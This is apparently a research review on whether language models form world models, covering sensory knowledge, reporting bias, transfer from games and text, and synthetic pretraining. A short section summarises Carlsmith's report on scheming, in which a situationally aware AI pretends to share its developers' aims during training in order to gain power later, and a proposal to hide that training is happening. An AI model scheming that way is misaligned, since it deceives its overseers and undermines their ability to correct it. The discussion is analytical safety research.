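Both results count against Marcus's stronger statement that language models never form proper world models of anything, though neither demonstrates the stable, general record he wants. *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, a reply to an earlier version of his argument, argues that people's world models are also messy approximations. It reports that a five-year-old did only a little better than GPT on some of Marcus's questions. Occasional absurd mistakes therefore don't prove that a system has no model. Still, an experienced chess player almost never moves a queen through a knight, so the messiness of people's models doesn't excuse every failure.

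Marcus's best point may be that a model can have knowledge without using it reliably. ChatGPT correctly explained that a queen can't jump over a knight, but then made that move in a game. In *LLMs are not like you and me*, he says that LLMs can't reliably use a world model even when given one, such as the rules of chess. Finding the rule inside the model with a probe wouldn't answer this objection.

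### Knowing that it is a model

Othello-GPT cannot learn that people built it and are training it, however well it plays. A language model's training text, by contrast, describes computers, AI companies and model weights, often in detail, and explains how developers reward some answers and discourage others.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this kind of knowledge situational awareness. On his definition, a model has it if it understands that it is a model in a training process, what that process will reward, and what the world is like in general. A model that has read about language models could describe AI training accurately without applying the description to itself, just as a man with amnesia could read a newspaper report about a missing dentist without realising that he is the dentist. A chatbot's ability to state its own name is also weak evidence of situational awareness, since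 developers can train it to give that answer.

Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) treats situational awareness as a requirement for scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims during training to gain power later. A system that doesn't know it is in training has no reason to pretend. Carlsmith considered a situationally aware model with goals of its own, somewhat more capable than a human and trained by standard methods on long, varied, real-world tasks. He gave a subjective probability of about 25% that such a model would perform well in training largely to gain power.

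A response to the report in an online discussion proposes that developers train a powerful system inside a simulated world and censor anything that could reveal computers, AI or the people outside. They could then study how it behaves with less risk that it was changing its behavior because it thought it was being watched.

By the proposal's own account, this would give up modern world knowledge, and with it most of the immediate economic value of the training. A system that has never encountered the idea of a computer can't fix software, and one that knows nothing of modern institutions can't advise on a divorce. Developers would therefore have to train a second, uncensored system to sell, which would roughly double the cost by the proposal's estimate. The second system would have the knowledge the first lacked, so good behaviour in the simulation might not carry over to it.

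## What does text leave out?

People write to tell each other things, so they tend to leave out what the reader already knows. Researchers call this tendency reporting bias. Someone who wants yellow bananas just writes "bananas" on a shopping list, but someone who wants unripe ones has to write "green bananas". Reporting bias leaves gaps in training text even when developers haven't deliberately censored any subject.

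### The colour of bananas

"Green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana" in the Google Books collection, according to Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*. To test whether language models inherit such distortions, they asked online workers how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of 11 colours. They then compared the answers with the colours text-only models predicted after prompts such as "Most bananas are".

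Writers mention an object's colour less often when it is predictable. In Google Books, a colour word came before the names of objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, in 5.6% of their appearances, compared with 20.3% for objects that can be any colour, such as shirts. For the single-colour objects, language models' predictions had a correlation of about 0.63 with the colour counts in text but only 0.40 with people's judgements. The best model, a version of RoBERTa, named the typical colour of 43% of these objects, while choosing the colour word that most often precedes the object's name gives 44%. Paik and colleagues concluded that training on text alone limits what a model can understand.

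Results from larger models soon weakened that conclusion. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, tested two text-only models, GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, on the same objects. When the prompt included five worked examples, the smallest GPT-3 got about 20% of the single-colour objects right and the largest got about 82%. The largest PaLM reached 81%. Of ten PaLM errors the researchers examined, only one was a clear mistake, an answer that picnic baskets are red. As PaLM grew, its answers moved closer to people's judgements and slightly further from the counts in text.

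A model can learn that bananas are yellow even from text in which "green banana" is more common than "yellow banana". This is possible because those counts include only colour words directly before the noun, so they miss sentences like "bananas turn yellow as they ripen". Liu and colleagues also suggest that large models may have learned how people use "most", since people who mention a green banana rarely claim that most bananas are green. Reporting bias therefore distorts the simplest statistics of text more than it distorts what the text implies.

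### How colours relate to each other

A model could pass the banana test by matching objects to colour words, without any information about which colours look alike. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) tested for this information in three text-only models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. They used CIELAB, a colour space in which the distance between two colours corresponds to how different they look to people. Its three axes run from dark to light, green to red and blue to yellow.

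For every pair among 18 common colour words, the researchers measured how similar each model's representations of the two words were and how similar the two colours look. The rank correlation between the two measures reached 0.33 for RoBERTa and about 0.25 for the other models, and it disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours. In BERT, as in CIELAB, violet is close to purple, lavender and pink, and far from olive and black.

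They also fitted a linear map from the representations to CIELAB, which seemed much more successful. It explained about 75 percentage points more of the variation in real colours than in shuffled ones. But they represented each colour sample by averaging the vectors of the words 51 people used for it. That average already contains information about the colour, since a sample that half the people call "blue" and half call "green" is probably turquoise. Even arbitrary vectors for the 18 words might therefore do well, and simple word counts scored 70 to 72 points. The similarity test is better evidence, and shows that these models had a rough layout of the colours.

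### Tones, flavours and instruments

Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate how similar two stimuli are, from 0 to 1. The prompts gave each stimulus in writing. Colours, for example, appeared as hex codes such as #FF0000, the notation that web designers use for pure red. Each prompt also contained three real human ratings as examples. The researchers averaged ten ratings for each pair and compared them with people's judgements:

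| Stimuli | Number | Best model | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch of tones | 25 | GPT-4 | 0.92 |
| Loudness of tones | 8 | GPT-3.5 | 0.89 |
| Colours | 14 | GPT-4 | 0.89 |
| Spoken consonants | 16 | GPT-4 | 0.57 |
| Flavours | 10 | GPT-3.5 | 0.54 |
| Timbre of instruments | 12 | GPT-3.5 | 0.42 |

The score for consonants is better than it looks, because the ratings of two halves of the human group correlated at only 0.46. However, four of the "six modalities" involve hearing, and none involves smell, touch or movement.

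Notation may also explain part of the success. A hex code gives the amounts of red, green and blue, so colours that look alike tend to have similar numbers. The name "oboe" gives no such information about the sound, and timbre had the lowest score. But similar numbers can't explain all of the results for pitch. Western listeners hear two notes an octave apart as especially alike, although other pairs are closer in frequency, and the models' ratings had the same peak at the octave. The models could have learned this from books on music.

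Language also affected how GPT-4 divided colours. When the researchers gave it the hex codes of 330 colours and a list of 15 names, it separated dark blue (*siniy*) from light blue (*goluboy*) in Russian, as Russian speakers do. In English it chose "turquoise" for 46 colours, while people chose it for 15.

### What people smell, touch and kick

The results are less impressive in Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. The researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini to rate words on 18 features, and compared their ratings with those from two large surveys of people. Seven features are non-sensorimotor, such as how pleasant a thing is (its valence) and how easy it is to imagine. Six concern the senses, including sensations inside the body, and five concern movement, such as how much people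 experience a flower through actions of the foot or torso. The sensory and motor comparisons covered 4,442 words.

The models objected at first that they had no bodies, so the researchers asked what "human beings" experience instead. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), gives median correlations for the two OpenAI models, along with most of these examples:

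| Feature | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor features, median | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Sensory and motor features, median | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Valence | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Ease of imagining | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Experience through sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Experience through the foot or leg | 0.38 | 0.58 |

People also disagree with each other, so Xu and colleagues checked whether each model agreed with individual people as well as those people agreed with each other. GPT-3.5 did on four of the seven non-sensorimotor features and PaLM did on two, but neither of these text-only models did on any of the 11 sensory and motor features. GPT-4, which was also trained on images, did on all seven non-sensorimotor features, four of the six sensory features and two of the five motor features.

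The researchers also compared which words each model and each person treated as similar overall. For the OpenAI models, agreement with people was clearly lowest in the motor domain. For Google's models, it was about equally low in the sensory and motor domains.

They suggest two reasons why movement is hard for models. Motor concepts may depend more than sensory ones on having a body, or people may describe movement less often. The second would be another case of reporting bias, since people who pick up a cup rarely write about how their shoulder moved. In a commentary on the study, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, ask how much sensory experience language already contains. A low score could mean that people rarely put an experience into words, even if words could convey it.

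### Is it the measure or the model?

These studies seem to disagree about how much sensory knowledge a model can get from text, partly because they tested different models. On the same question about sight, GPT-4's answers correlated with people's nearly three times as strongly as GPT-3.5's did. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) also reports that GPT-4's and GPT-4o's word ratings are closer to people's than GPT-3.5's are. Images may have helped GPT-4, but Xu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3, which takes only text, performed about as well.

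The choice of measure matters at least as much. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) gave the same 21 models two kinds of task. In one, the models listed whatever came to mind for 293 abstract nouns. For "art", a person might list a painting, a favourite concert and a feeling of awe. The researchers sorted the answers into sensory and motor content, emotions and internal states, social content, and word associations, then compared the mix for each noun with people's. The best model's average correlation with people was 0.37, while the researchers estimate that two groups of people would reach 0.97. The models gave more word associations and fewer emotions than people did.

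In the other task, the models rated 751 nouns on 14 stated dimensions, such as emotion, touch and morality. The best correlation was 0.76, against an estimated human limit of 0.89. Larger models did better at rating but not reliably better at listing. So a model may have information about how a concept relates to the senses and feelings but not produce it unless asked for it. The 21 models included recent multimodal ones, so a lack of images can't be the only cause of the poor listing scores.

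The two studies also asked for different kinds of judgment. Marjieh and colleagues asked for comparisons within one sense, such as whether red looks more like orange than like blue, and plenty of text reveals these. Xu and colleagues asked for ratings of degree, such as how strongly people experience a flower through the torso, which people seldom discuss.

Worked examples can also improve models' results. Marjieh and colleagues supplied three human ratings with every question. PaLM scored 53% on single-colour objects without examples and 81% with five. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* reports that further training on some of the human ratings improved models' ratings of sensory and motor strength. Some low scores may therefore reflect models' unfamiliarity with how people use a rating scale. That can't fully explain the low scores, because GPT-3.5 matched people's ratings of how pleasant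 things are without such help.

### What people born blind know

People born blind learn how things look largely from what others tell them, which makes them a useful comparison. Marina Bedny's research group has studied what they know about the appearance of animals. Xie and Alanwar (2026) review this and other work on language and perception in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, and report that blind people's knowledge agrees with sighted people's on most dimensions but diverges on colour.

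Blind people might have acquired this knowledge by remembering descriptions, such as "flamingos are pink", or by inferring how an animal looks from other facts about it. If they mainly relied on memory, colour should be among the things they know best, because it takes only one word to describe, whereas a shape may take several sentences. If they mainly relied on inference, colour should be among the things they know least well, because someone who knows that an animal is a bird can infer that it has feathers, wings and a beak, but not that it is pink. The finding that colour is their weak point therefore favours inference.

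The two methods should also lead to different mistakes. Someone who relies on remembered descriptions can only guess what a hippopotamus's skin is like if they have never heard it described. Someone who uses inference might reason that hippos are mammals and mammals have fur, and wrongly conclude that hippos are furry. This is a sensible error, and other people reasoning from the same facts would make it too.

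Liu and colleagues found that RoBERTa's top answer for the colour of most bananas was green. This looks like an error of recall, because the answer repeats the most common description. GPT-3's better answers don't show that it uses inference, because its training text may have contained the right descriptions. A person has taken in roughly 30 to 400 million words by the age of 20, according to Xie and Alanwar, while a large language model trains on a thousand to a hundred thousand times as many. A model's mistakes about rarely described animals would reveal more about how it reaches its answers than its overall score would.

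Blind people, however, learn from more than text. They stroke cats, handle toy elephants and ask questions when something puzzles them. They can learn about shape and texture by touch, but not colour, which is another reason colour might be hardest for them. The comparison shows that people can learn a great deal about appearance without sight, but not that they could do so from words alone.

### How much has a four-year-old seen?

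Yann LeCun, who ran Meta's AI laboratory for 12 years, thinks text is too poor a source to produce real intelligence. He argues that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). He has founded a company to build systems based on this idea.

One way to support the argument is to compare how many bytes of data each receives. The calculation needs three assumptions:

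- A child who is awake for 11 hours a day has been awake for about 16,000 hours by the age of four, or 58 million seconds.
- Each retina sends the brain about 10 million bits per second, so two eyes send 2.5 million bytes. Xie and Alanwar take the figure for one retina from a study that recorded cells in guinea pigs and scaled the result up to the human eye.
- A text corpus contains ten trillion tokens, at about four bytes each.

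The child's eyes have then sent 58 million × 2.5 million, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ bytes. The text amounts to 4 × 10¹³ bytes, so the child is ahead by a factor of about 3.6. Other reasonable assumptions give very different answers:

| What is counted | Bytes | Compared with ten trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Four years of vision | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 3.6 times as much |
| Four years of all the senses, at 10⁹ bits per second | 7.2 × 10¹⁵ | 180 times as much |
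| Four years of behaviour, at 10 bits per second | 7.2 × 10⁷ | about 1/560,000 |
| Thirty trillion tokens of text | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ | 3 times as much |

The rates for the senses and behaviour also come from Xie and Alanwar, who consider such estimates accurate only to about a factor of ten. With thirty trillion tokens of text, the estimates for vision and text are nearly equal. The very low figure for behaviour measures what people do and doesn't limit what they learn, but it shows how much the answer depends on whether we count information at the senses or in behaviour.

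Raw visual data are highly redundant. A child who looks at a wall for a minute receives 150 million bytes from her eyes, and nearly all of them repeat what she saw in the first second. Text is repetitive too, but usually much less so. Xie and Alanwar point out that the word "car" takes a few bytes, while a photograph of a car takes a few hundred thousand. Engineers can compress such a photograph to a caption and a little extra data, then have an image generator redraw it. The new picture loses some details, but the generator can supply most of the rest because it has learned what cars look like.

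Redundancy in visual data weakens LeCun's comparison of bytes but doesn't defeat his argument. A wall that looks the same from one second to the next gives a toddler evidence that walls stay where they are, a fact that people hardly ever write down. LeCun's argument is therefore stronger as a claim about which facts the senses supply than as one about the amount of data.

Blind children, who get no visual data, are further evidence that the number of bytes matters less than what they contain. Xie and Alanwar cite estimates from the 1980s of about 10⁶ bits per second for touch, 10⁵ each for hearing and smell, and 10³ for taste. Over four years, these senses would supply about 9 × 10¹² bytes, less than a quarter of the text corpus. Yet a blind four-year-old knows that a spoon stays where she leaves it, because she has often reached for it and found it there.

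## Does language training carry over to new tasks further than game training?

A network trained only on games can't answer a question about Peru because its inputs and outputs contain no words. Comparing it with a language model on factual questions would therefore be pointless, but researchers can measure transfer, which is how training on one kind of data affects performance on another.

A fair comparison would train two copies of the same network, one on a game and the other on text, with equal computing power, and then test both on a task unlike either. Nobody seems to have published this experiment. The closest studies either compare text with something other than a game, such as photographs or random symbols, or train a network on games after it has learned from text.

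### From text to other kinds of data

Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021), in *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*, took GPT-2, a text-only model from 2019, and froze its main layers so that further training couldn't change them. They gave it new input and output layers, and trained only these and a few other small parts. For one image task, the trained parts made up about 0.086% of the network's weights. Almost all the processing therefore happened in layers that had learned only from text.

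They did the same with networks that had different histories. One had learned to recall strings of random bits, one had learned to classify photographs, and one had random weights. On two simple tasks with bits, all three kinds of pretraining led to perfect scores. The other five tasks gave these accuracies:

| New task | Text | Random bits | Photographs | No pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working out nested list operations | 38.4% | 35.4% | 37.4% | 34.3% |
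| Handwritten digits | 98.0% | 97.8% | 97.8% | 91.7% |
| Small colour photographs | 68.2% | 62.6% | 72.5% | 61.7% |
| The same photographs in grey, one pixel at a time | 38.6% | 36.7% | 43.0% | 36.1% |
| Protein folds | 12.7% | 7.8% | 7.5% | 9.3% |

Training on text helped on every task, but training on random bits gave almost all of the same improvement on handwritten digits, so getting better at reading digits evidently doesn't require knowledge of the world. The comparison also wasn't quite fair, since the photograph network had a slightly different design and the bit network was trained on only one narrow task.

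Reid, Yamada and Gu (2022), in *Can Wikipedia Help Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, tested whether pretraining on text helps with control tasks. In offline reinforcement learning, a network learns from a fixed record of another system's attempts, without making any of its own. The records came from Atari games and from simulated bodies that hop, walk or run. On the simulated bodies, where 0 is random movement and 100 is expert control, a network with no pretraining averaged 74.7. Training the same network to predict Wikipedia articles first raised its average to 78.3, and GPT-2 averaged 80.1. The wrong pretraining could be much worse than none, as a network first trained to predict the pixels of images averaged only 3.7.

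Training the hopper was also faster after Wikipedia pretraining, taking 36 minutes instead of 2 hours 47 minutes. Reid and colleagues predicted that everyone would use language models for this kind of work.

Wikipedia has articles about walking, so it was possible that facts about movement had helped. *Pre-training with Synthetic Data Helps Offline Reinforcement Learning*, published the following year, makes this unlikely. For *Pre-training with Synthetic Data Helps Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), researchers generated data from a Markov chain, a process in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. Their chain had 100 symbols, and they set its probabilities at random. Across 12 sets of records, with 20 runs on each, the networks averaged:

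| Pretraining | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 67.7 |
| Wikipedia | 69.9 |
| Markov chain | 73.6 |

Pretraining on the Markov chain worked better than pretraining on Wikipedia, with a quarter as many training updates. Even sequences of independent random symbols, which contain no facts, no grammar and nothing to predict, beat Wikipedia. Pretraining on them may just give the weights values that make later training go more smoothly, although the experiment doesn't establish the cause. Either way, the gains that Reid and colleagues found don't seem to depend on Wikipedia's content.

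Developers sometimes start game-playing networks from language models. The network in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) has 355 million weights, and its developers started with GPT-2's weights, replacing only the token vectors. But language training may not always help. In the Othello experiments with seven language models, it made several of them worse at predicting legal moves.

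### From one game to another

Game-trained networks can struggle even with new levels of a game they know. In CoinRun, a simple platform game, a program can generate as many levels as researchers want. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), researchers trained nine agents on different numbers of levels and tested them on new levels from the same program. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did much better on those levels than on new ones. The gap was still noticeable with 16,000 training levels, which suggests that even then, what the agents had learned was to some extent specific to the levels they had practised on.

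Transferring a network to a different game is difficult because each of its inputs has a fixed meaning. An input that marks the rooks in chess has no obvious use in Go. *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants* (2021) deals with this by matching inputs and outputs that have the same meaning in two board games. It describes earlier successes in the field as limited, but reports successful transfer between variants of a game and between distinct games, sometimes with no further training. The method depends on a common description of the games, which people had to design. Text provides much of this without that design work, since "capture" means roughly the same in a chess manual as in a Go manual.

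That may be why recent studies of transfer between games mostly use models already trained on language. Meng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Gym-V*, built 179 visual tasks, including Sudoku, chess and arcade games, for training models that process images and text. Training on a category that required varied skills improved performance in many other categories, while training on a narrow category could worsen performance elsewhere. Both effects were stronger in tasks with many turns. Adding captions to the images improved learning in every environment the researchers tested, and removing a game's written rules could stop a model from learning it at all.

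In *Investigating Knowledge Transfer Across Interactive Dialogue Games*, Momentè, Shopnil and colleagues (2026) looked for transfer between games that people play by talking. They fine-tuned 15 copies of a language model, each on 585 transcripts of one role in one of nine games, then had every copy play all the roles.

Practising a game wasn't always the best way to get better at it. In Codenames, one player gives clues that point a teammate to certain words in a list. A copy of the model trained to give these clues scored 0.27 at the role, but a copy trained to pick out a grid of symbols from a description scored 0.44. Practice at finding a hidden word through yes-or-no questions made the model worse at that role, while practice at drawing grids from instructions raised its score there to 0.47.

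Transfer could also be one-sided. Every copy trained on another game did worse than the original model at a text adventure, although the copy trained on the adventure matched or beat the original at eight other roles. Similarities in how training changed the copies' weights hardly predicted which games would help each other. Individual scores are also uncertain, because each role had only about 20 held-out games for testing.

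### From games to mathematics

The most striking claims for game training concern mathematics. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, used self-play to train language models on text versions of noughts and crosses, a negotiation game and Kuhn Poker, a tiny form of poker with three cards. The researchers then gave each model eight tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning. Qwen3-4B, a model with about four billion weights, had these averages:

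| Training after pretraining | Average on eight tests |
|---|---|
| None | 34.0% |
| Imitating a larger model's play in three games | 39.7% |
| Self-play at Kuhn Poker | 43.4% |
| Self-play at three games | 44.5% |

The researchers found that the model used some of the same methods in its written reasoning about games and about mathematics. In poker, for example, it learned to work through the possible cases and calculate an expected value (the average result of a choice, weighted by probability), and both are useful in mathematics problems. The gain varied a lot between models. Llama-3.1-8B, which had already been trained to follow instructions, improved by only 2 percentage points.

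Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) obtained similar results in *Play to Generalize* with a model that also processes images. They trained it on a two-player version of Snake and on a game of judging how far a 3D object had turned. Its average score on visual mathematics tests rose more than that of a comparable model trained on mathematics problems. Snake helped more with questions about coordinates, and the rotation game helped more with questions about angles and lengths.

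Their training data contained no equations or worked solutions, but it did include mathematical language. The researchers had GPT-4o write advice for the prompts, such as finding the nearest apple in Snake by calculating Manhattan distances (the number of steps along a grid). They report that this kind of advice mattered for the transfer to mathematics.

The trained model also nearly doubled its total score on seven Atari games it hadn't practised, from 1,253 to 2,251. But 700 of those 998 extra points came from Ms. Pacman, a game that awards many points at a time. The model did no better at Pong, and its score at Breakout fell from 9 to 0.

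Other training with no mathematics in it has similar effects, which suggests that games may not be special. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, trained the same Qwen3-4B model by reinforcement learning on four kinds of problem. The table shows how many percentage points it gained on a test of each kind:

| Training problems | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
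| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Training on logic problems about people who always lie or always tell the truth raised the model's mathematics score almost as much as training on mathematics problems did, but training on mathematics did little for its logic score. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because the model had read a great deal of mathematics during pretraining and much less about logic puzzles. On this account, reinforcement learning of almost any kind teaches the model to make better use of what it has already learned from text, so it can't help much with subjects the model has read little about.

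The starting scores support this reading. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Yang and colleagues' model began at about 40%. Liu and colleagues measured the same model at 73.4% on the same test before it had played any games, and self-play raised its score only to 78.2%. Differences in prompting or scoring must explain most of the gap between 40% and 73%. Some of the improvement Yang and colleagues found may therefore come from the model learning to finish its answers and set them out properly.

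Training on one subject can also worsen performance on another. After Yang and colleagues had trained the model on science, further training on mathematics cut its science score from 38.3% to 25.4%. In *ChessArena* (2025), training a language model on chess improved its results on a mathematics competition and logic puzzles, and adding chess to a mixture of mathematics and programming problems helped with one programming test. But imitating chess examples could lower scores on other programming tests, and in some mixtures chess slightly reduced the mathematics score.

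These results don't show how far a game-only network's abilities carry over, because every model had learned from text first. AlphaZero, which trained only on games, can't do algebra, even though it has had far more practice at a far harder game than Kuhn Poker.

### Training on data about nothing

If pretraining can help without supplying facts, it should still help when the data contains no facts about the world. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) started with two networks that had random weights. One, the generator, wrote short computer programs. A simple machine ran each program, which output a string of bytes such as 1, 1, 2, 3, 5. The other network, the learner, practised predicting the next byte.

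The generator gets a reward for programs whose output would move the learner's weights further in the direction that recent training has moved them. This favours patterns the learner is partway through learning. The reward is small for patterns it has already mastered and for random noise, which it could never learn to predict.

The learner never trained on natural data, yet it got steadily better at predicting web text, images, speech, melodies and DNA as the researchers spent more computing power on self-play. Its loss followed the curve

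L(C) = E + A · C<sup>−b</sup>

where C is the amount of computation, E is the level the loss would approach with unlimited computation, and A and b are constants fitted to the results. For text, b was 0.123, which means that ten times the computation removed about 25% of the loss above E. The published values for networks trained on text itself are between 0.048 and 0.099, or about 10% to 20%.

This doesn't make the learner a better language model. Its loss falls towards a different floor, E, which Cowsik and colleagues expect to be higher because the learner never receives any facts. Their networks were small, with fewer than 25 million weights. They never trained the networks on natural data, but they used some text and DNA to choose the training settings, so the results aren't completely independent of natural data.

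Self-play also helped when the researchers did train the learner on natural data. Its performance levelled off after 320 million tokens of sound recordings, compared with 496 million for a network that started from random weights. For images, the figures were 421 million and 588 million. Much of its lead in accuracy had disappeared by then, so the main benefit was faster learning.

Gu, Payani and Ellis (2026), in *PRECOCIAL*, used a language model to design the data. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote programs that produce streams of abstract symbols, with patterns such as nested brackets, sorted lists and stacks of items. A filter rejected any English words. The researchers pretrained a tiny network of 0.69 million weights on each program's output, fine-tuned it on a real task and kept the programs that led to the best results. They then compared networks pretrained on these programs with networks that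 had only the fine-tuning. For text and code, the measure is perplexity, where lower is better and a value of 5 means the network is as unsure as if it were choosing among five equally likely bytes:

| Task | Measure | No pretraining | Abstract symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia articles | Perplexity | 5.60 | 5.28 |
| Children's stories | Perplexity | 2.93 | 2.81 |
| Python files | Perplexity | 3.20 | 3.21 |
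| Python functions | Perplexity | 5.51 | 4.00 |
| Stacking blocks into a given arrangement | Solved | 0% | 21.6% |
| Sliding-tile puzzle | Solved | 1.4% | 24.6% |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes to targets) | Solved | 0.7% | 8.6% |
| Reaching a target number by arithmetic | Solved | 5.6% | 16.1% |

The block-stacking result averages very different runs, since three of the nine networks solved no problems. Across the language and code tasks, pretraining again mainly sped up learning, and its advantage over other artificial data shrank with more fine-tuning.

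Claude has read an enormous amount of text, so the programs it wrote might have contained hints about the tasks. Gu and colleagues checked this by repeating the block-stacking search without telling Claude what the task was. Claude then wrote no rules about planning, but networks pretrained on its programs still solved 19.6% of the problems. The researchers also found that programs chosen for stacking blocks or for Sokoban prepared a network for English and Python about as well as programs chosen for those languages. The networks must therefore have learned something that block puzzles and encyclopedias have in common.

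### Computation and facts

A network can carry over both computation and facts from its training to new tasks. Computation here means ways of processing a sequence that work whatever its symbols stand for, such as copying an earlier item, matching a closing bracket to its opening one, or keeping a count. Facts about particular things apply more narrowly. For example, knowing the capital of Peru helps only with questions that involve Peru.

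Cowsik and colleagues build this distinction into a formula for a network's loss:

L = E + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sub>c</sub><sup>β</sup> + C/D<sub>u</sub><sup>γ</sup>

Here N is the number of weights, D<sub>c</sub> is the amount of "contingent" information the network has received (facts about one particular world), and D<sub>u</sub> is the amount of "universal" structure (patterns that occur in many kinds of data). E is again the lowest possible loss, and the other letters, now including C, are constants. Self-play can increase D<sub>u</sub> without limit, but it does not change D<sub>c</sub>. The formula fits the results but is still a proposal, because the experiments could not measure D<sub>c</sub> and D<sub>u</sub> separately.

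A network can learn universal structure from Wikipedia, Othello or a random program, but it can learn the capital of Peru only from data that Peru has somehow affected.

The formula also helps explain why researchers found that Wikipedia's facts helped so little in the control tasks. The simulated hopper's joint angles reached the network as plain numbers through a new input layer. Even if the network had learned from Wikipedia that knees bend, nothing connected that fact to any of those numbers. Facts can carry over only if the new task comes in a form the network can recognise, which for a language model usually means words. For example, if its instructions mention a glass, a robot controller built on a language model can use the fact that glass breaks.

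When a task is given in words, better computation can make stored facts more useful. After Liu and colleagues trained a language model through self-play at Kuhn Poker alone, its score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, rose from 30.6% to 37.0%. Kuhn Poker is a three-card game that teaches no science, so the facts must have come from pretraining, and poker must have improved how the model reasoned with them or presented its answers.

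Language training carries over further than game training in at least one respect: it supplies facts that a network can use in any task people describe in words, and games supply none. We don't yet know whether it also teaches more general computation than a rich game would for the same effort. Lu and colleagues found that frozen networks trained on text beat those trained to recall random bits on all five of the harder tasks, but recalling random bits is a much less rich exercise than chess.

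The best kind of training may also depend on the task. Cowsik and colleagues compared self-play with pretraining on artificial grammars, which generate nested sequences somewhat like sentences. The grammars were better preparation for text and code, while self-play was better for images, music and speech.

### Unfamiliar games

The leading general models can now learn some games they have never seen. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts players in small game-like environments without instructions, so they have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) reports that people can solve all the environments, while the best AI model at the time scored about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 has since scored 30.16%, according to the foundation's page *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026).

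In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation gives two launch-day scores for OpenAI's newest model. They differ because of the harness, the software that passes the game to the model, manages its memory of earlier turns and sends back its moves. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which is the score to compare with those of other models. It scored 99.9% with a harness that used memory features designed by OpenAI.

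These results are impressive for a general system, but training on text alone can't explain them. Astra's training also included images, audiovisual material and reinforcement learning. The models that scored below 1% in March had also been trained on vast amounts of text, so text is unlikely to explain the improvement over the next six months. The 37-point difference between Astra's two scores came from changes to the software around the model, not to what the model had learned.

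## Do models trained on text and on images represent the world alike?

A network trained on photographs and a network trained on text learn from records of the same world. If each picks up some of that world's structure, they might organise what they learn in similar ways, although neither has received the other's data. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks trained on different kinds of data, for different tasks, are already converging on a "shared statistical model of reality". In terms of Plato's cave, photographs and sentences are shadows of the same events, and a network that models either well enough comes to represent those events.

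### Comparing neighbours

Researchers can't compare two networks number by number. The networks may use vectors of different lengths, and the first number in one has nothing to do with the first number in the other. Huh and colleagues compare neighbours instead. They give pictures to the image network and the pictures' captions to the language model. For each item, they find the k items with the closest representations in each network and count how many the two lists share. The score for item i is

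s<sub>i</sub> = |N<sub>image</sub>(i) ∩ N<sub>text</sub>(i)| / k

where N<sub>image</sub>(i) and N<sub>text</sub>(i) are the two lists. The average over all items is the mutual nearest-neighbour score.

Suppose there are five captioned pictures and k is 2:

| Picture and caption | Nearest two by image | Nearest two by caption | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A cat on a sofa | 2, 3 | 2, 3 | 1 |
| 2. A dog on a sofa | 1, 3 | 1, 3 | 1 |
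| 3. A cat in a tree | 1, 4 | 1, 4 | 1 |
| 4. A bird in a tree | 3, 5 | 2, 3 | 0.5 |
| 5. A bus on a bridge | 3, 4 | 1, 2 | 0 |

The image network puts the bird near the bus because both photographs are mostly sky, while the language model puts the bird near the dog because both are animals. The average score is 0.7, but two unrelated networks would average 0.5 because each picture has only four possible neighbours. Huh and colleagues used ten neighbours and 1,024 items, so unrelated networks would score about 0.01.

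### The original finding

The pictures and captions came from Wikipedia. Language models that were better at predicting text had neighbours that more closely matched those of the image networks, and better image networks also matched the language models more closely. Language models that matched the image networks more closely also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

Huh and colleagues suggest several reasons for convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and training tends to favour simple solutions. They also give a mathematical argument about an idealised world in which every event produces exactly one picture and one sentence, and either is enough to identify the event. Some networks learn by judging whether two observations occurred close together in time. With enough data, the similarity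 such a network gives to observations a and b approaches

log [ P(a | b) / P(a) ] + constant

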